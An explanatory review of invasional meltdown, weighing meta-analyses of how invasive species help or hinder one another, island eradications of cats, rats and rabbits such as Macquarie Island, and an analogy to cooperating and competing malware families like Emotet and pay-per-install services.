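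In the proposed mechanism, mussels clear the water so that more light reaches the waterweed, and the waterweed gives young mussels a surface to settle on. Water clarity in winter roughly doubled after the mussels arrived, which supports the first part of this, but the team did not measure how many mussels settled on the waterweed. Across 24 locations, the two species were significantly associated in only one of the five years tested. Falling nutrient pollution had been helping plants to return since 1990.

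In 2018 both species declined, while most native water plants increased. Wegner and colleagues suggest that the invaders had begun to compete for space, since dense mussels can stop the waterweed from rooting and dense plants can leave the mussels short of food. One bad year could have other causes, but if this explanation is right, the two species helped each other only while they were scarce and began to hinder each other as they became common. That would slow an invasion rather than accelerate it.

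## How common facilitation is: reviews, meta-analyses and experiments

Single cases, such as the waterweed and mussels of the Müggelsee, can show whether invaders help one another, but not how often. To estimate how often, ecologists combine the results of many studies, and the answer has depended on their method. Reviews that count the studies for and against invasional meltdown find that most support it. Meta-analyses, which average the measured effects of invaders on one another, find that harm slightly outweighs help among plants and greatly outweighs it among animals.

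### Counting the studies that support meltdown

Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, searched the literature for tests of six hypotheses. Invasional meltdown had the most support, from 77% of 30 tests. Biotic resistance had support from only 29% of 129 tests.

The search for meltdown studies used the word "meltdown". Ecologists who find one invader helping another have a reason to use that word, but those who find two invaders competing may never mention it. A study of two non-native crayfish fighting over shelter would count against the hypothesis, but this search could easily miss it.

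The share of tests supporting meltdown also fell by 41 percentage points between the earlier half and the later half, the largest drop for any of the six hypotheses. If the halves were about equal in size, nearly all the early tests supported meltdown and little more than half of the later ones did. Jeschke and colleagues call this a decline effect and give publication bias as one possible cause. Findings that support a new idea are easier to publish, and contrary findings become interesting only once the idea is established. Researchers also tend to look first where they expect a strong effect. With only 30 tests, though, the size of the drop is uncertain.

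In *Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown*, Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues (2017) assembled a larger set of studies. They screened 637 papers that cited Simberloff and Von Holle's 1999 article and found 150 with relevant data. Of these, 95 (63%) supported meltdown, 35 (23%) questioned it and 20 (13%) were undecided, with no clear trend over time. Ricciardi and Simberloff give the number of studies as 876, but that is the number of citations the 1999 article had received by May 2017.

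Most of this support is for the weaker interpretations of meltdown. Of the studies of one-way help, 74% supported meltdown. Of the studies in which two invaders affected each other, 53% supported it and 41% were evidence against it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 21 studies measured effects on a whole community, and only three measured effects on an ecosystem. Most of these also supported meltdown, but Braga and colleagues found almost no information on whether the rate of invasion was rising.

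Their finding that species from the same native range gave weaker support is less solid than it looks, because it depends on how they weighted the studies. They based the weights on each study's methods, number of species, type of interaction and ecological level. The weights ran from 3 to 1,024, so one study could count as much as 340 others. With weights, 31% of the evidence on species with a shared range supported meltdown, compared with 58% for species without one. Without weights, the figures were nearly equal, at 58% and 61%. Half of the studies also gave no information on whether the species shared a native range.

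### Measuring how much invaders affect one another

Jackson (2015), in *Interactions among multiple invasive animals*, used a meta-analysis to combine 57 comparisons from many studies of how invasive animals did with and without another invader, measured by growth, diet, abundance, behavior or survival. On average, animals did worse with another invader present, by 0.69 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual results vary). In controlled experiments they did worse by 0.97 standard deviations, but field studies showed no significant effect.

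Jackson notes that Kuebbing and Nuñez (2015) had reached a similar result for non-native plants, whose interactions were mostly negative or neutral. *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), now the largest synthesis on plants, uses 4,415 observations from 122 experiments. On average, growing with another non-native species reduced a plant's performance by 18%. The table compares the tallies from three of these reviews.

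| Review | What it counts | Help, or support for meltdown | Harm, or evidence against it | Neutral or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braga and colleagues | 150 studies of all kinds of species | 63% | 23% | 13% |
| Jackson | 179 effects of one animal on another | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| He and colleagues | 4,415 effects of plants on plants | 12% | 18% | 70% |

The strong claim of meltdown depends on help being at least as common as harm. The last two rows show that harm is more common between animals and between plants.

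The plant meta-analysis uses a measure called the log response ratio:

ln RR = ln(performance with another non-native species ÷ performance without one).

Suppose a plant weighs 10 grams without the other species. If it weighs 5 grams with the other species, the log response ratio is ln(0.5), or −0.69. If it weighs 20 grams, the ratio is ln(2), or +0.69. A halving and a doubling therefore average to zero, whereas averaging the percentage changes, −50% and +100%, gives a gain of 25%.

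A log response ratio of x corresponds to a proportional change of e^x − 1, where e is about 2.718. The average in the plant data was −0.198, which is a loss of 18%, since e^(−0.198) is 0.82. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, was −0.291 to −0.105, or a loss of between 25% and 10%.

He and colleagues classed 70% of interactions as neutral because their confidence intervals included zero. This can happen because the neighbor had no effect, or because the experiment was too small to detect one. Suppose that plants average 10 grams without another species and 8.2 grams with it, with a standard deviation of 2.5 grams in each group. With five plants per group, the 95% confidence interval for the log ratio of the two averages runs from −0.54 to +0.15, and the result counts as neutral. With 40 plants per group, it runs from −0.32 to −0.08, and the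 same 18% loss counts as competition.

The average loss is more reliable than the shares, because it does not depend on that cutoff. The shares might also be quite different if each experiment counted equally, because 15 experiments in Europe supplied 64% of the observations.

Jackson also compared the joint impacts of two invaders with the sum of their separate impacts, using 45 measurements of native species from 15 papers. The joint impact was additive (equal to the sum) in 58% of cases, antagonistic (less than the sum) in 38% and synergistic (more than the sum) in only 4%. Nearly all the cases were aquatic. Antagonistic impacts can arise even if neither invader hinders the other, but the results give little reason to expect that the impacts of two invaders will usually be synergistic.

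### Why the counts and the averages disagree

Part of the gap comes from what counts as support. Braga and colleagues counted any positive effect of one invader on another, and most of the studies they reviewed were done for other purposes. In one, Bartuszevige and Gorchov studied which birds spread an invasive shrub's seeds and found that a non-native bird was an important carrier of living seeds. This counts as support for meltdown even if the shrub would have been just as common without the bird. A meta-analysis, by contrast, needs measurements with and without the other invader, and only 57 of Jackson's 179 cases had them.

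The reviews also differ in which kinds of partners they cover. Plants that grow side by side need the same light, water and nutrients, so they are likely to compete. An ant and a scale insect, like those behind the Christmas Island supercolonies, can each supply something the other lacks. That pair could in principle appear in a meta-analysis of animals, but neither of these meta-analyses could include a pine and its root fungus, or a fig and its wasp. Braga and colleagues did include such pairs. Similar invaders may well tend to compete while very different ones often help each other. Testing this would take a meta-analysis of plants with their pollinators, seed carriers and microbes, including partnerships that researchers had no reason to expect would matter.

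Even among plants, the effect depends on the kind of neighbor. Nitrogen-fixing neighbors helped in 16.7% of cases and harmed in 9.3%, while other neighbors helped in 11.1% and harmed in 19.7%. This fits the examples of the firetree and *Falcataria*, which enrich poor Hawaiian soils. But these figures are averages across many soils, so they can't show how much a nitrogen-fixer would help where nitrogen is scarcest.

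The design of an experiment also affects the result. In an additive design, researchers add a second species to a pot that already holds the first, which makes it more crowded. In these experiments, 34.0% of interactions were competitive and 2.2% were facilitative. In a replacement design, researchers keep the number of plants the same and swap some of them for the second species. In those experiments, 16.7% of interactions were competitive and 12.0% were facilitative.

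A plant in a replacement experiment can do better only because its new neighbor competes with it less than a plant of its own species would. The meta-analysis counts that as facilitation, even though the neighbor may not have helped. Replacement experiments supplied 3,640 of the observations, so they account for roughly 437 of the 520 facilitative results, or 84%. Real help between plants may therefore be rarer than the 12% in the table.

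The meta-analysis may also miss some of the help that invaders give one another, because experiments in pots without native plants cannot detect help that comes from suppressing natives. A newcomer seldom grows alone, because native plants usually occupy the ground. Suppose it would weigh 10 grams alone, 8 grams beside another invader and 6 grams beside a native plant. An experiment that compares the first two weights would record a 20% loss. But if the other invader has displaced the native plant, the newcomer grows a third larger than it would have beside the native. He and colleagues think such indirect help is possible, because non-native plants suppress natives more strongly than they suppress one another.

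Field observations support meltdown more often than experiments do. When researchers compared natural sites where an invader grew with and without others, 36.6% of the results were facilitative, compared with 11.2% in experiments. But field observations are easier to misinterpret, because fertile or disturbed ground may suit several invaders at once even if none of them helps another. In central China, a team led by He surveyed 3,039 plots that contained non-native plants and found two or more non-native species in 39% of them. That figure measures how often invaders have the chance to interact, but not how they affect one another.

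Short experiments can underestimate facilitation. Most of the plant experiments lasted less than a year, which is long enough for seedlings to compete but not for a shrub to enrich the soil or for birds to spread its seeds. The yellow crazy ant lived on Christmas Island for decades before its supercolonies formed.

An average can also hide a rare but very strong effect. Suppose that 19 pairs of invaders reduce each other's numbers by 20% and one pair increases tenfold. The average log response ratio is

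(19 × ln 0.8 + ln 10) ÷ 20 = −0.097,

which converts to a loss of 9%. The average is correct, but someone managing the place where the twentieth pair lives would have an outbreak to deal with. The plant results varied far more than chance alone would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. Help among animals was also concentrated in a few species. Zebra mussels provided it in 47% of the positive cases that Jackson found in fresh water.

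Publication bias also affects the meta-analyses, though not necessarily in favor of meltdown. In the plant data, the less precise results tended to show larger losses. This could happen if small experiments that found strong competition were more likely to be published than small ones that found nothing, in which case the true average loss would be less than 18%. The researchers calculated that it would take 955,589 unpublished results averaging zero to make the overall loss statistically insignificant. A true average of zero is therefore very unlikely, but the loss could still be smaller than they estimated.

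### Whether earlier invaders help later ones

Planting order gives a rough test of whether established invaders make it easier for newcomers to establish. Non-native plants faced competition in only 4.9% of cases when they were planted before their neighbors, compared with 33.2% when they were planted after. Being planted second was a disadvantage on average, as biotic resistance predicts. The comparison would be more useful if it also showed how later-planted non-natives did beside established native plants.

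Researchers test whether an invader affects later ones through the soil by growing one species in a pot, removing it and planting another in the same soil. The plant meta-analysis included 15 experiments of this kind. On average, growing a different non-native species in the soil first neither helped nor harmed the next plant. Facilitation occurred in 6.8% of cases in these experiments, compared with 12.1% in the others.

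Individual species can still benefit. He et al. describe an experiment by Kuebbing and others with Chinese privet, an invasive shrub. Two other invasive woody plants, a honeysuckle and a buckthorn, grew better in soil where privet had grown than in uninvaded soil. He et al. also cite Zhang and colleagues for evidence that soil organisms can weaken competition among non-native plants. Weaker competition would let more invaders live together, but it would speed up invasion only if newcomers did better in the altered soil than in soil that native plants had occupied.

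### Experiments with three or more invaders

Most experiments test only two species at a time, so they don't show whether facilitation increases as invaders accumulate. The plant meta-analysis suggests that it might. Plants did worse in mixtures of two or three non-native species than with their own species or alone. The average effect was neutral in mixtures of four and strongly positive in mixtures of eight or more. Performance was 65% higher with four species than with two, and 173% higher with eight or more than with two.

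This is the most favorable result for meltdown in the plant data, but it comes from only 14 experiments, with 139 observations, that used three or more species. It could also arise without any species helping another. Suppose that one of ten available species grows far larger than the rest. A random mixture of two species has a 20% chance of including it, and a mixture of eight has an 80% chance. If researchers report only the total weight of the invaders, mixtures with more species will tend to do better because they more often include the largest one. Native plants lost more as the number of non-native species rose, as expected under either explanation.

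Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive plant richness and abundance synergistically amplify co-invasion success*, avoided part of this problem by testing three invaders from the daisy family in every combination. In a greenhouse in Qingdao, China, they planted 48 seedlings from eight native species in each of 176 containers. Some containers then received no invaders, and the rest received 12, 24 or 48, belonging to one, two or three species. Each total was divided equally among the species, so adding species did not increase the number of plants.

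After about five months, invaders made up a larger share of the plant material above ground where there were more invasive species, especially at high densities. Each invasive species grew at least as well as expected from the containers where it was the only invader. Native plants suffered little from a single invasive species but grew much less where several invaded at high density.

The researchers present this as experimental evidence for meltdown. It is good evidence that a mixture of these invaders harmed natives more than the same number of plants of one species, but weaker evidence that the invaders helped one another. An invader in a mixture has fewer of its own kind to compete with, and replacement experiments like this one cannot separate the effect of that reduced competition from help by other invaders. The soil measurements did not identify a source of help either. Total nitrogen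 was higher where more species had invaded, but the invaders' growth was not related to it.

The containers allow a stricter test, because some held 12 plants of one invasive species and others held 12 of that species plus 12 of another. If the first species grew larger in the more crowded containers, that would be hard to explain unless the second species had helped it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether invaders can establish themselves. The team replaced any invader that died in the first two weeks. The invaders were also about 20 centimeters tall when planted, twice the height of the native seedlings at their own planting. The three species are related and may use resources in similar ways. Hu and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to mixtures of less similar plants, such as grasses with legumes.

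A study of marine animals found the opposite pattern. Beshai, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *Biotic resistance or invasional meltdown?*, hung 16 plastic plates in two harbors in southern California and photographed the animals that settled on them over 18 weeks. They identified 29 kinds, 20 of them non-native. The more non-native species a plate already had, the fewer it gained, or the more it lost, over the next two weeks. This held even after the researchers accounted for free space. Non-native species still covered more of the plates than native ones for most of the study, so resistance to further species did not give native species an advantage.

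The pattern fits biotic resistance, but it could also arise without any interaction between species. Suppose each of 20 species has a 30% chance of being on a plate at every count, whatever else lives there. The average plate then has six species. A plate with nine will on average lose three by the next count, and a plate with three will gain three. Real colonies last longer than this example assumes, which would weaken the pattern but not remove it. Counting arrivals separately from losses would help distinguish the two explanations. Beshai and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which researchers assembled similar communities and found that those with more species were harder to invade. This makes resistance the more likely explanation.

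They suggest several reasons why they saw no meltdown. One of the invaders, a bryozoan called *Watersipora*, gives other animals a surface to live on and has apparently helped invaders elsewhere. But its feeding parts may stop larvae from settling, and it takes up space that newcomers need. The photographs also recorded only animals attached to the plates, and *Watersipora* may help animals that move around more, such as the non-native amphipods common on tubeworm reefs in Elkhorn Slough.

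## When removing one invader releases another

In the meta-analyses of plants and animals, invaders hinder one another more often than they help. Removing one invader may therefore improve conditions for the others. Non-native plants grow an average of 18% less beside another non-native species, according to He and colleagues. At that rate, removing the neighbor could let the remaining plant grow about 22% larger (1 ÷ 0.82).

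Ecologists use the term "release" for the growth of a population after it loses a competitor, predator or herbivore that held it down. In facilitation, by contrast, a species is harmed by losing the other. On Christmas Island, the scale insects collapsed after researchers poisoned the ants, so the ants had been helping them. If the scale insects had multiplied instead, it would have meant that the ants had been holding them back.

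When one invader eats another, the prey helps the predator by feeding it, while the predator limits the prey. Most of the pairs Ricciardi counted in the Great Lakes were of this kind. The order of removal matters because removing the prey starves the predator, but removing the predator first lets the prey increase.

Removing an invasive species can release another in several ways. When a predator is removed, its prey can increase, which ecologists call mesopredator release if the prey is itself a smaller predator, such as a rat that cats eat. Removing a grazer can help weeds as well as native plants, since grazers eat both. When a weed is removed, another weed can take over the light and ground it had been using.

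### Cats, rats and birds

At least 80 islands have both introduced cats and introduced rats. Cats kill so many birds that conservationists usually try to remove them first, but rats eat eggs and chicks. Courchamp et al. (1999), in *Cats protecting birds*, modeled what happens to the birds when the cats go. With simplified symbols, their equations for the numbers of birds (B), rats (R) and cats (C) are

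dB/dt = bB(1 − B/K) − pR × B/(S + B) − uC × B/(B + R)

dR/dt = rR[1 − R/(B/p + S/s)] − vC × R/(B + R)

dC/dt = cC[1 − C/(B/u + R/v)]

Here b, r and c are growth rates, K is the number of birds the island can support, and S is the rats' other food, such as seeds and insects. In a year, a rat would eat p birds if it ate only birds, or s units of other food if it ate only that. A cat would eat u birds if it ate only birds, or v rats if it ate only rats. Birds make up B/(S + B) of the rats' food and B/(B + R) of the cats' prey. The food supply could feed B/p + S/s rats and B/u + R/v cats.

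Removing the cats deletes the last term of the first equation, which helps the birds, and the last term of the second, which lets the rats multiply. Courchamp et al. found that the rats could then quickly drive the birds extinct.

Fan, Kuang and Feng (2005), in *Cats protecting birds revisited*, pointed out a flaw in these equations. If there are no birds, the cats eat vC rats a year however scarce the rats are. They built a more realistic model, in which predators need time to find and handle prey and get in one another's way, and it showed the same danger. Once the cats have gone, the birds die out if

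d < f(1 − bi/a),

where d is the rats' death rate, f is how fast they multiply on other food, i is how much they interfere with one another, and a is how readily they catch birds. There is no term for cats. The condition means that rats living on other food would be numerous enough to kill birds faster than the last few birds could breed. In one example f is 1, b and a are both 0.8 and i is 0.6, which puts the limit at 0.4. The rats' death rate was 0.38, and the birds died out after the cats did. Enough poison to raise that rate above 0.4 would have prevented extinction, though the birds might have stayed scarce.

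Removing cats can also harm birds without wiping them out. Takimoto and Nishijima (2022), in *A simple theory for the mesopredator release effect*, worked out when this happens by treating the number of cats as something managers control. Suppose that the island would hold L rats if it had no cats or birds, and that each cat kills rats at a rate y per rat. The rats then level off at L(1 − yC/r), so each cat lowers their number by Ly/r. If each rat kills birds at a rate z per bird and each cat kills them at a rate x, the cats do the birds more good than harm when

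zLy/r > x.

Counting birds as extra food for the rats does not change this condition. The table uses their values, in arbitrary units, with x at 0.5 and y, z and r each at 1.

| Rats the island could hold (L) | Birds with cats (C = 0.5) | Birds without cats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Cats therefore protect birds only where the island can support many rats. Cats must also reduce rats more than they reduce birds, relative to how fast each breeds (y/r > x/b), or the birds would disappear first.

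That requirement is hard to meet when the prey are seabirds, because they breed slowly. *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey* (Russell, Lecomte and colleagues, 2009) used growth rates of 4 a year for rats and 0.03 for petrels. At those rates, a cat would have to be more than 133 times as likely to kill any given rat as any given petrel.

Russell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way, using their own model. Cats kill adult petrels as well as chicks, whereas rats usually kill only chicks. At the model's death rates, roughly one fledgling in five lives to breed, so it takes about five fledglings to replace one adult. In the simulations, cats drove the petrels extinct within 50 years, while rats alone only reduced their numbers. Removing 80% of the cats each year let the petrels recover even where the rats multiplied, but removing 20%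 did not. This result depends on rats killing few adults, so it does not apply to small storm petrels, which rats can kill at any age.

### Petrels on Little Barrier Island

Field evidence for mesopredator release comes from Cook's petrel on Little Barrier Island, New Zealand. Using 25 years of records, Rayner and colleagues reported in 2007 that the petrels bred less successfully after managers removed the cats, and more successfully after they removed the Pacific rats too. The improvement after the second removal is stronger evidence that the rats were responsible than the earlier drop alone. But the population did not necessarily fall when breeding success did, since more adults may have survived without cats.

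Breeding success fell at high sites but not at low ones, although rats seemed to have more alternative food lower down. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the table. Takimoto and Nishijima propose that plentiful food may have drawn the rats away from the petrels. This is possible, but if extra food can either cause release or prevent it, we cannot use the theory to predict the outcome at a site without measuring the rats' numbers and diet.

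### The rabbits of Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island covers 128 square kilometers of the Southern Ocean, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. People brought cats there in the early 1800s and rabbits in the 1870s. By one estimate from the 1970s, the cats were killing 60,000 seabirds a year. In 1998, Tasmania's Parks and Wildlife Service began a project to eradicate the cats, and it removed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose to a peak in 2006, and the rabbits stripped much of the island's vegetation.

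In 2009, Dana Bergstrom's team concluded that the loss of the cats had caused the increase. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that a second control on the rabbits had weakened at the same time. Rangers had released the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly rabbit disease, almost every year since 1978. The supply became irregular in 1999, the last batch expired in April 2002, and stocks ran out in 2006. Two decades of low rabbit numbers had also let the vegetation grow back, so the remaining rabbits had plenty to eat.

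Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. The rabbits had established themselves when cats were already there, and they numbered between 50,000 and 150,000 before the virus arrived. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, but 2,000 female rabbits could produce almost 40,000 young in a year.

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues answered in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* that cats had once had many more seabirds to eat, and that by 1997 rabbits were their main food. They also reran their models for 1991 to 2006, adding the number of rabbits that rangers had hit each year with virus-soaked pellets. They set this number close to zero from 2003, when the virus had expired. Removing the cats accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits in the model based on one set of counts and 40,000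 in the model based on another. They described the virus's effect as small in the first model, and it was not statistically significant in the second.

The virus's effect looks small partly because the models express it per hit. In the first model, the loss of the cats multiplied the number of rabbits by 1.46, and about 485 fewer hits a year would have had the same effect. In the second, the figures are 1.77 and 636. The team plotted yearly hits on a scale that runs to 1,600, so a drop of several hundred is plausible. The fading virus could have contributed about as much as the loss of the cats.

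The models also compare years with cats to years without them, so the estimated effect of the cats could include the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, such as the regrown vegetation. Autumns were warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive. The cats and the virus may even have worked together, since rabbits blinded by the disease are easier to catch and cats may have killed some that would otherwise have recovered. If so, the increase cannot be divided neatly between the two. The loss of the cats probably contributed to the increase, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

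### Removing three pests at once

The Parks and Wildlife Service then decided to eradicate the rabbits, ship rats and house mice together, because the same poison bait would kill all three. Springer, who managed the project, describes it in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (2016). The Tasmanian and Australian governments committed A$24.7 million in 2007. Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010, after helicopters had baited only 8% of the island.

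In February 2011, before trying again, the team released a different virus that killed an estimated 80% to 90% of the rabbits. Most of the carcasses had time to rot or be eaten before the bait fell, so scavenging seabirds would find fewer poisoned rabbits. Searchers found 0.93 dead animals per hectare baited in 2010 but 0.11 in 2011, even though helicopters baited the whole island twice that year. Springer credits the virus with most of the improvement.

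Hunters with dogs killed the last rabbits in November 2011. By March 2014, teams had walked more than 92,000 kilometers and the island was free of all three pests. According to ACAP's *The Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project gets formally assessed*, an official evaluation found that the work finished a year early and about 20% under budget.

Removing the rabbits released the plants they had been eating, as intended. Springer reports a substantial recovery of native vegetation. Ten years after the project ended, a biologist quoted in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* described walking through tussock grass twice his height. Giant petrels and skuas died from eating poisoned animals, but their numbers are returning to former levels.

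### Weeds that follow weeds

When people clear a weed, another may grow in its place because it gets more light, because the first weed changed the soil, or because the clearing disturbed the ground. Only the extra light counts as release. The changed soil is facilitation that continues after the first weed is gone.

The death of firetrees in Hawaii is a fairly clear example of release. Introduced grasses spread under the dead trees, although the soil there held no more nitrogen than the soil under live ones. Lodgepole pines in New Zealand left a different problem. After they were felled, their root fungi stayed in the soil and helped the next invader, Douglas-fir.

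The remedies differ too. Planting native species that cast shade might hold back a weed that needs light, but it would not remove the fungi from the soil. After felling pines, managers would also need to pull up Douglas-fir seedlings for as long as the fungi survive.

### How often removal backfires

Ballari et al. (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, found eight studies that compared how native species fared with two invasive vertebrates and with only one. Across the studies' 128 measurements, native species did slightly worse on average with one invader than with two. The difference ranged from 0.06 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on which kind of invader was missing, and was not significant when the missing invader was a herbivore.

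This is an average effect, so it does not show how often removals backfire. The sample is also narrow, with 109 of the measurements coming from fish and tadpoles, only 19 from islands, and 106 involving two carnivores. Comparing one invader with two also differs from eradicating one. In a replacement experiment, removing one species means adding more of the other, which could harm native animals even if neither invader had been holding the other back.

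A better estimate would start from a list of completed eradications on islands where another invader remained, including those that nobody wrote up because nothing surprising happened. Researchers could begin with islands that had both cats and rats, and compare bird numbers before and after each removal with those on similar islands where both predators stayed.

Removing an invader might backfire in South Africa's Breede River. Kontou, Khosa and colleagues (2026), in *Complex interactions among invasive fishes and flow barriers*, looked for signs of invasional meltdown in a 2016 survey of 15 sites along the river. Instead, they found invaders that seem to hinder one another. Black bass, North American predators that hunt by sight, appear to do less damage where sharptooth catfish are common and the water is muddy. Kontou and colleagues think this helps the endangered Berg-Breede whitefish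 survive at very low numbers.

If they are right, removing the catfish could release the bass. But the survey captured only one point in time, and muddy water might limit the bass even without catfish. Fish diversity was lower where catfish were more common, so removing catfish might help other native fish while harming the whitefish. Weirs divide the river, so managers could try removing catfish from one stretch and watch the bass there before removing them elsewhere.

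### What to remove first

Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney argued in 2001 that managers should work out who eats whom before choosing which invader to remove. Ballari et al. adapted their approach to vertebrates. Removing a top predator may release a smaller predator or a grazer, while removing prey may cause the predator to hunt native animals instead. Fan and colleagues cite New Zealand, where stoats switched to other prey after the loss of rats. Native predators can also switch prey. IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island* describes a study of brown skuas' increased predation on native species after the eradication.

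Removing predator and prey together avoids both problems, if the methods exist. Where they don't, the models lead to conflicting recommendations because they represent different birds. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulations, removing only the cats did not save the birds. Controlling the rats first let the birds persist, and removing the cats afterward brought them back to full numbers. In Russell and colleagues' model of long-lived seabirds, it is better to remove the cats even if the rats can't be removed until later, because cats kill breeding adults.

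Little Barrier and Macquarie show that a second eradication can repair damage that followed the first, but we can't tell whether a different order would have worked better, because managers didn't try one on a comparable island. On Amsterdam Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, managers reportedly stopped trying to reduce the number of cats because rats and mice increased. That is a reason to have rodent control ready before reducing the cats, but not necessarily a reason to leave the cats alone.

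Managers also need a reliable way to control the remaining invader between removals. The Macquarie plan relied on the myxoma virus to control rabbits, but supplies ran out. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that if managers had expected a large increase in rabbits, they would have made more effort to use other controls as soon as they knew that production of the virus would stop.

Waiting to remove everything at once would also have done harm. When planning for the joint eradication began, the largest island that anyone had cleared of ship rats was less than a tenth the size of Macquarie. If the cats had stayed until the baiting of 2011, they would have killed about 660,000 more seabirds at the rate estimated in the 1970s, though the true number would probably have been lower because seabirds had become scarce by the 1990s. The benefits of removing the cats came quickly. In May 2000, researchers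 confirmed that grey petrels were breeding on the island for the first time in more than 80 years.

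## How malware families help and hinder one another

A malware family is a group of programs that share malicious code and usually an operator. Many families infect the same poorly protected computers, so they can affect one another much as invasive species in a lake do. Facilitation here means any effect of one family that helps another infect more machines, last longer on them or do more damage. When police shut down a network of infected computers, the result is uncertain, as it is when managers remove cats from an island. Criminals who relied on the network may lose business, or their competitors may take over its victims.

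### Openings left by earlier worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In August 2001, the worm Code Red II left a hidden way into the web servers it infected. Nimda appeared the next month and used those openings as one of several ways to spread. The relationship was commensal because Code Red II helped Nimda but got no help in return, and facultative because Nimda could also spread without that help.

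Doomjuice, a worm that appeared in February 2004, could spread only to machines that an earlier worm, Mydoom, had already infected. But Doomjuice also carried a copy of Mydoom's source code, which suggested that the same people had written both. If so, Doomjuice was a later stage of Mydoom, and the case is poor evidence that separate malware families help one another.

### Paying for a place on an infected machine

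Most later examples of help involve money. In a pay-per-install service, a client pays to have its program installed on a certain number of computers. The service pays affiliates to infect machines with a small program called a downloader, which fetches and runs the clients' programs. An affiliate may already run a botnet, a network of infected computers under remote control, and sell installations on it.

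In *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues studied this market by infiltrating four services. They wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders and requested malware as if from 15 countries. Between August 2010 and February 2011, they collected 1,060,895 downloads containing 9,153 distinct programs. The August downloads alone included 57 malware families.

The collection included 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families at the time. Others may have used services that the team did not infiltrate. But the study couldn't show how many of each family's infections were paid for, so it can't be used to estimate how much smaller these families would have been without the market. Similarly, pollination studies that count seeds but not plants don't show how much pollinators increase the number of plants.

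Judging by the prices, the help seems to have mattered. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the countries with the highest demand and $7 to $8 in those with the lowest. At those rates, an operator who lost a botnet of 100,000 machines could replace it for $10,000 to $18,000 in the United States or Britain, or for less than $1,000 in the cheapest parts of Asia.

Programs that share a machine also put one another at risk because, as Caballero and colleagues point out, every extra program makes the owner more likely to notice the infection and remove it. Suppose each program has a 5% chance per month of alerting the owner, who then cleans the whole machine. A program on its own has a 95% chance of lasting the month. If ten programs share the machine, that chance falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

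An operator may still gain by selling space on a machine. If the machine is worth $2 to its operator and an installation pays 10 cents, the sale is worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing the machine by less than five percentage points. The new program harms the resident one (+/−), but both operators profit (+/+), so the relationship is exploitation between the programs and mutualism between the operators.

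Even malware from direct competitors can end up on the same computer. When the team ran one downloader from a service called LoaderAdv in a controlled environment, it led to at least ten other programs being installed in less than ten minutes. They included Rustock and Pushdo, which both send spam, and downloaders for GoldInstall, a rival service. Some affiliates apparently bought installations from one service and resold them to another at a higher price.

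### Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank customers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. CERT-FR's *The malware-as-a-service Emotet* (2021), a French government report, says that from 2017 its operators used it to deliver other groups' malware instead. The report cites an estimate that the service cost about $2,000, and says the operators may also have taken a share of their customers' profits.

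In the best-known sequence, Emotet installed TrickBot, which had also started out in bank fraud, and TrickBot installed Ryuk, ransomware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The chain resembles the one from pigs to mosquitoes to malaria in Hawaii, except that the malaria parasite needs its mosquito, whereas Ryuk could be delivered another way. *Ryuk ransomware*, a report on the program's history, describes a shift towards delivery by a different loader, BazarLoader.

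Malware operators can change partners, unlike a fig tree, which can't replace its wasp, and Emotet gained customers this way from another delivery service, the Necurs botnet. According to CERT-FR, Necurs once sent 90% of the malware distributed by email worldwide. The operators of Dridex, TrickBot and IcedID then moved to Emotet, perhaps because they wanted more targeted attacks, and Necurs was left with crude spam.

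### Services that many groups share

Some services help many criminal groups at once, including groups that have no dealings with one another. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent out servers in places that foreign courts cannot easily reach. Access brokers sell access to company networks that they or others have already broken into. Some cryptocurrency exchanges launder the proceeds.

These services change conditions for later arrivals, as an ecosystem engineer does. But hosting companies and currency exchanges are not malware, so their help is closer to what ships and gardeners do for non-native species than to what one invader does for another.

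Password stealers are a better fit because they are malware, and criminals can use the logins they steal to enter company networks and infect more systems with other malware. The Dutch police announcement *Operation Endgame* (June 2026) reports that investigators found more than 24 million stolen logins from 384,000 computers, or about 60 per machine.

More stolen logins do not necessarily lead to more infections. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* reports that logins for 1.4 million websites had leaked, and that police cleaned 14,971 sites infected with SocGholish. If SocGholish's operators drew on those leaked logins, they had used only about 1% of them, so further thefts would have helped them very little.

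### Programs that evict their rivals

Malware families also attack one another. In early 2004, when versions of the email worm Netsky infected a computer, they removed two other worms, Bagle and Mydoom. Bagle's makers retaliated, and the two sides traded insults in text hidden inside their programs. One family can therefore destroy another's infections, but the feud may not have reduced the total number of infected computers, because both sides kept releasing new versions.

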